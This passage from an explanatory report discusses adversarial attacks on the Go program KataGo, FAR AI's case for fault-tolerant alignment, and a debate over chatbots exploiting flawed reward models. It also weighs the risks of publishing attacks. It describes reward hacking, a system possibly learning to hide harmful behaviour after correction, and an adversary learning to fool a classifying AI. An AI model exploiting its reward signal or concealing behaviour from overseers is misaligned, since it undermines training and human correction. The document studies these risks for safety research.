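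FAR AI therefore favours fault-tolerant alignment, which means finding training methods that still work when the helper has flaws. Its researchers saw this as more neglected than making the helpers robust, which many others had attempted with modest success. They gave a 20% chance that somebody would solve robustness before transformative AI, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. They modelled a late success on cryptography, where the 1975 standard DES was broken in 1999 but its 2001 successor was still secure in practice when they wrote.

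A commenter who discussed the argument with Gleave online thought the danger was much smaller. When a chatbot learns to exploit its reward model, the bad answers appear among those that people rate next. Their ratings correct the reward model, and training continues. The reward model only has to be accurate for the kind of answer the chatbot currently gives, not for every possible answer. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly harms sample efficiency, because developers need more human ratings to reach the same result. The commenter also said that sample efficiency seemed to improve as models grew, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it further. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

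Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary training with fresh human ratings, but he thought the loss of efficiency could be enormous. A manageable number of ratings will be enough if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but the number could grow exponentially if people have to correct nearly every exploit separately. He also worried about work that people cannot judge and so cannot correct. And if training rewards harmful behaviour for a while, a later correction might remove it or might only teach the system to hide it better. The commenter saw little reason to expect the system to learn to hide it, and thought that a chatbot which had merely learned to exploit a reward model would be less useful but not dangerous.

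Gleave suggested that developers could reduce the risk by training the chatbot briefly, using human ratings of its answers to improve the reward model, and then returning the chatbot to its earlier state while keeping the improved reward model. They would repeat this until people approved of the answers. The final chatbot should have received little or no reward for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The extra computing needed would also be a rough measure of how much the reward model's weaknesses add to the work of training.

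The Go experiments give each side some support. Once KataGo's developers had seen an attack, they could train against it using little computing power, as the commenter would expect. But this training did not work well against new kinds of ring, so attackers kept finding more, as Gleave feared. In Go, the final score also eventually exposes every mistake. The commenter's case is persuasive for tasks where people can recognise a bad answer, but much weaker for something like a very large computer program, where a flaw may go unnoticed for years.

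### The value and risk of trained attackers

KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either of the two weaknesses before their adversaries did, and conclude that training adversaries may be an important way to find flaws that ordinary use does not reveal.

But some people had already noticed both problems. The cyclic adversary turned a known oddity into a reliable way of winning from an empty board. That is still valuable, because developers had no way to know which of a program's many small misjudgements an opponent could use.

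The method requires grey-box access, early versions of the program to practise against and a great deal of computing. Few outsiders would have all of this for a private system, but its developer would. Automated attacks should therefore be more useful to developers testing their own systems than to outsiders attacking them, except where a developer publishes its model.

Even developers face two further limits. An adversary tends to settle on one successful trick, so a training run does not produce a list of weaknesses. The researchers found the ring attack only after they had blocked the early pass. The adversary also needs a clear signal of success. Go's rules provide one, but a search for harmful chatbot answers may need another AI system to classify the answers. The adversary could then learn to fool that system instead.

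Publishing an attack is risky because it may also work on programs whose developers have not prepared for it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless released their code with instructions for running it and put many game records on their website. They also gave game records to David Wu for training KataGo, and within weeks that training began to include rings. Because the attack was public, Wu and many others could confirm the weakness independently.

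KataGo's new training did not protect Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, whose final networks were already out, so their users were left with a flaw that anyone could read about. In Go, this means some lost games and perhaps some cheating. A published attack on a medical or financial system could do far more damage before every operator installed a fix.

One reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* welcomed the discovery because developers can remove a weakness that researchers find. The original attack did stop working against KataGo within months, but the broader weakness lasted much longer. If the researchers had waited for a complete repair before publishing, they might still not have published. Waiting only until developers had blocked the known attack would have meant a short delay, which would be easy to justify for a system whose failures can hurt people.
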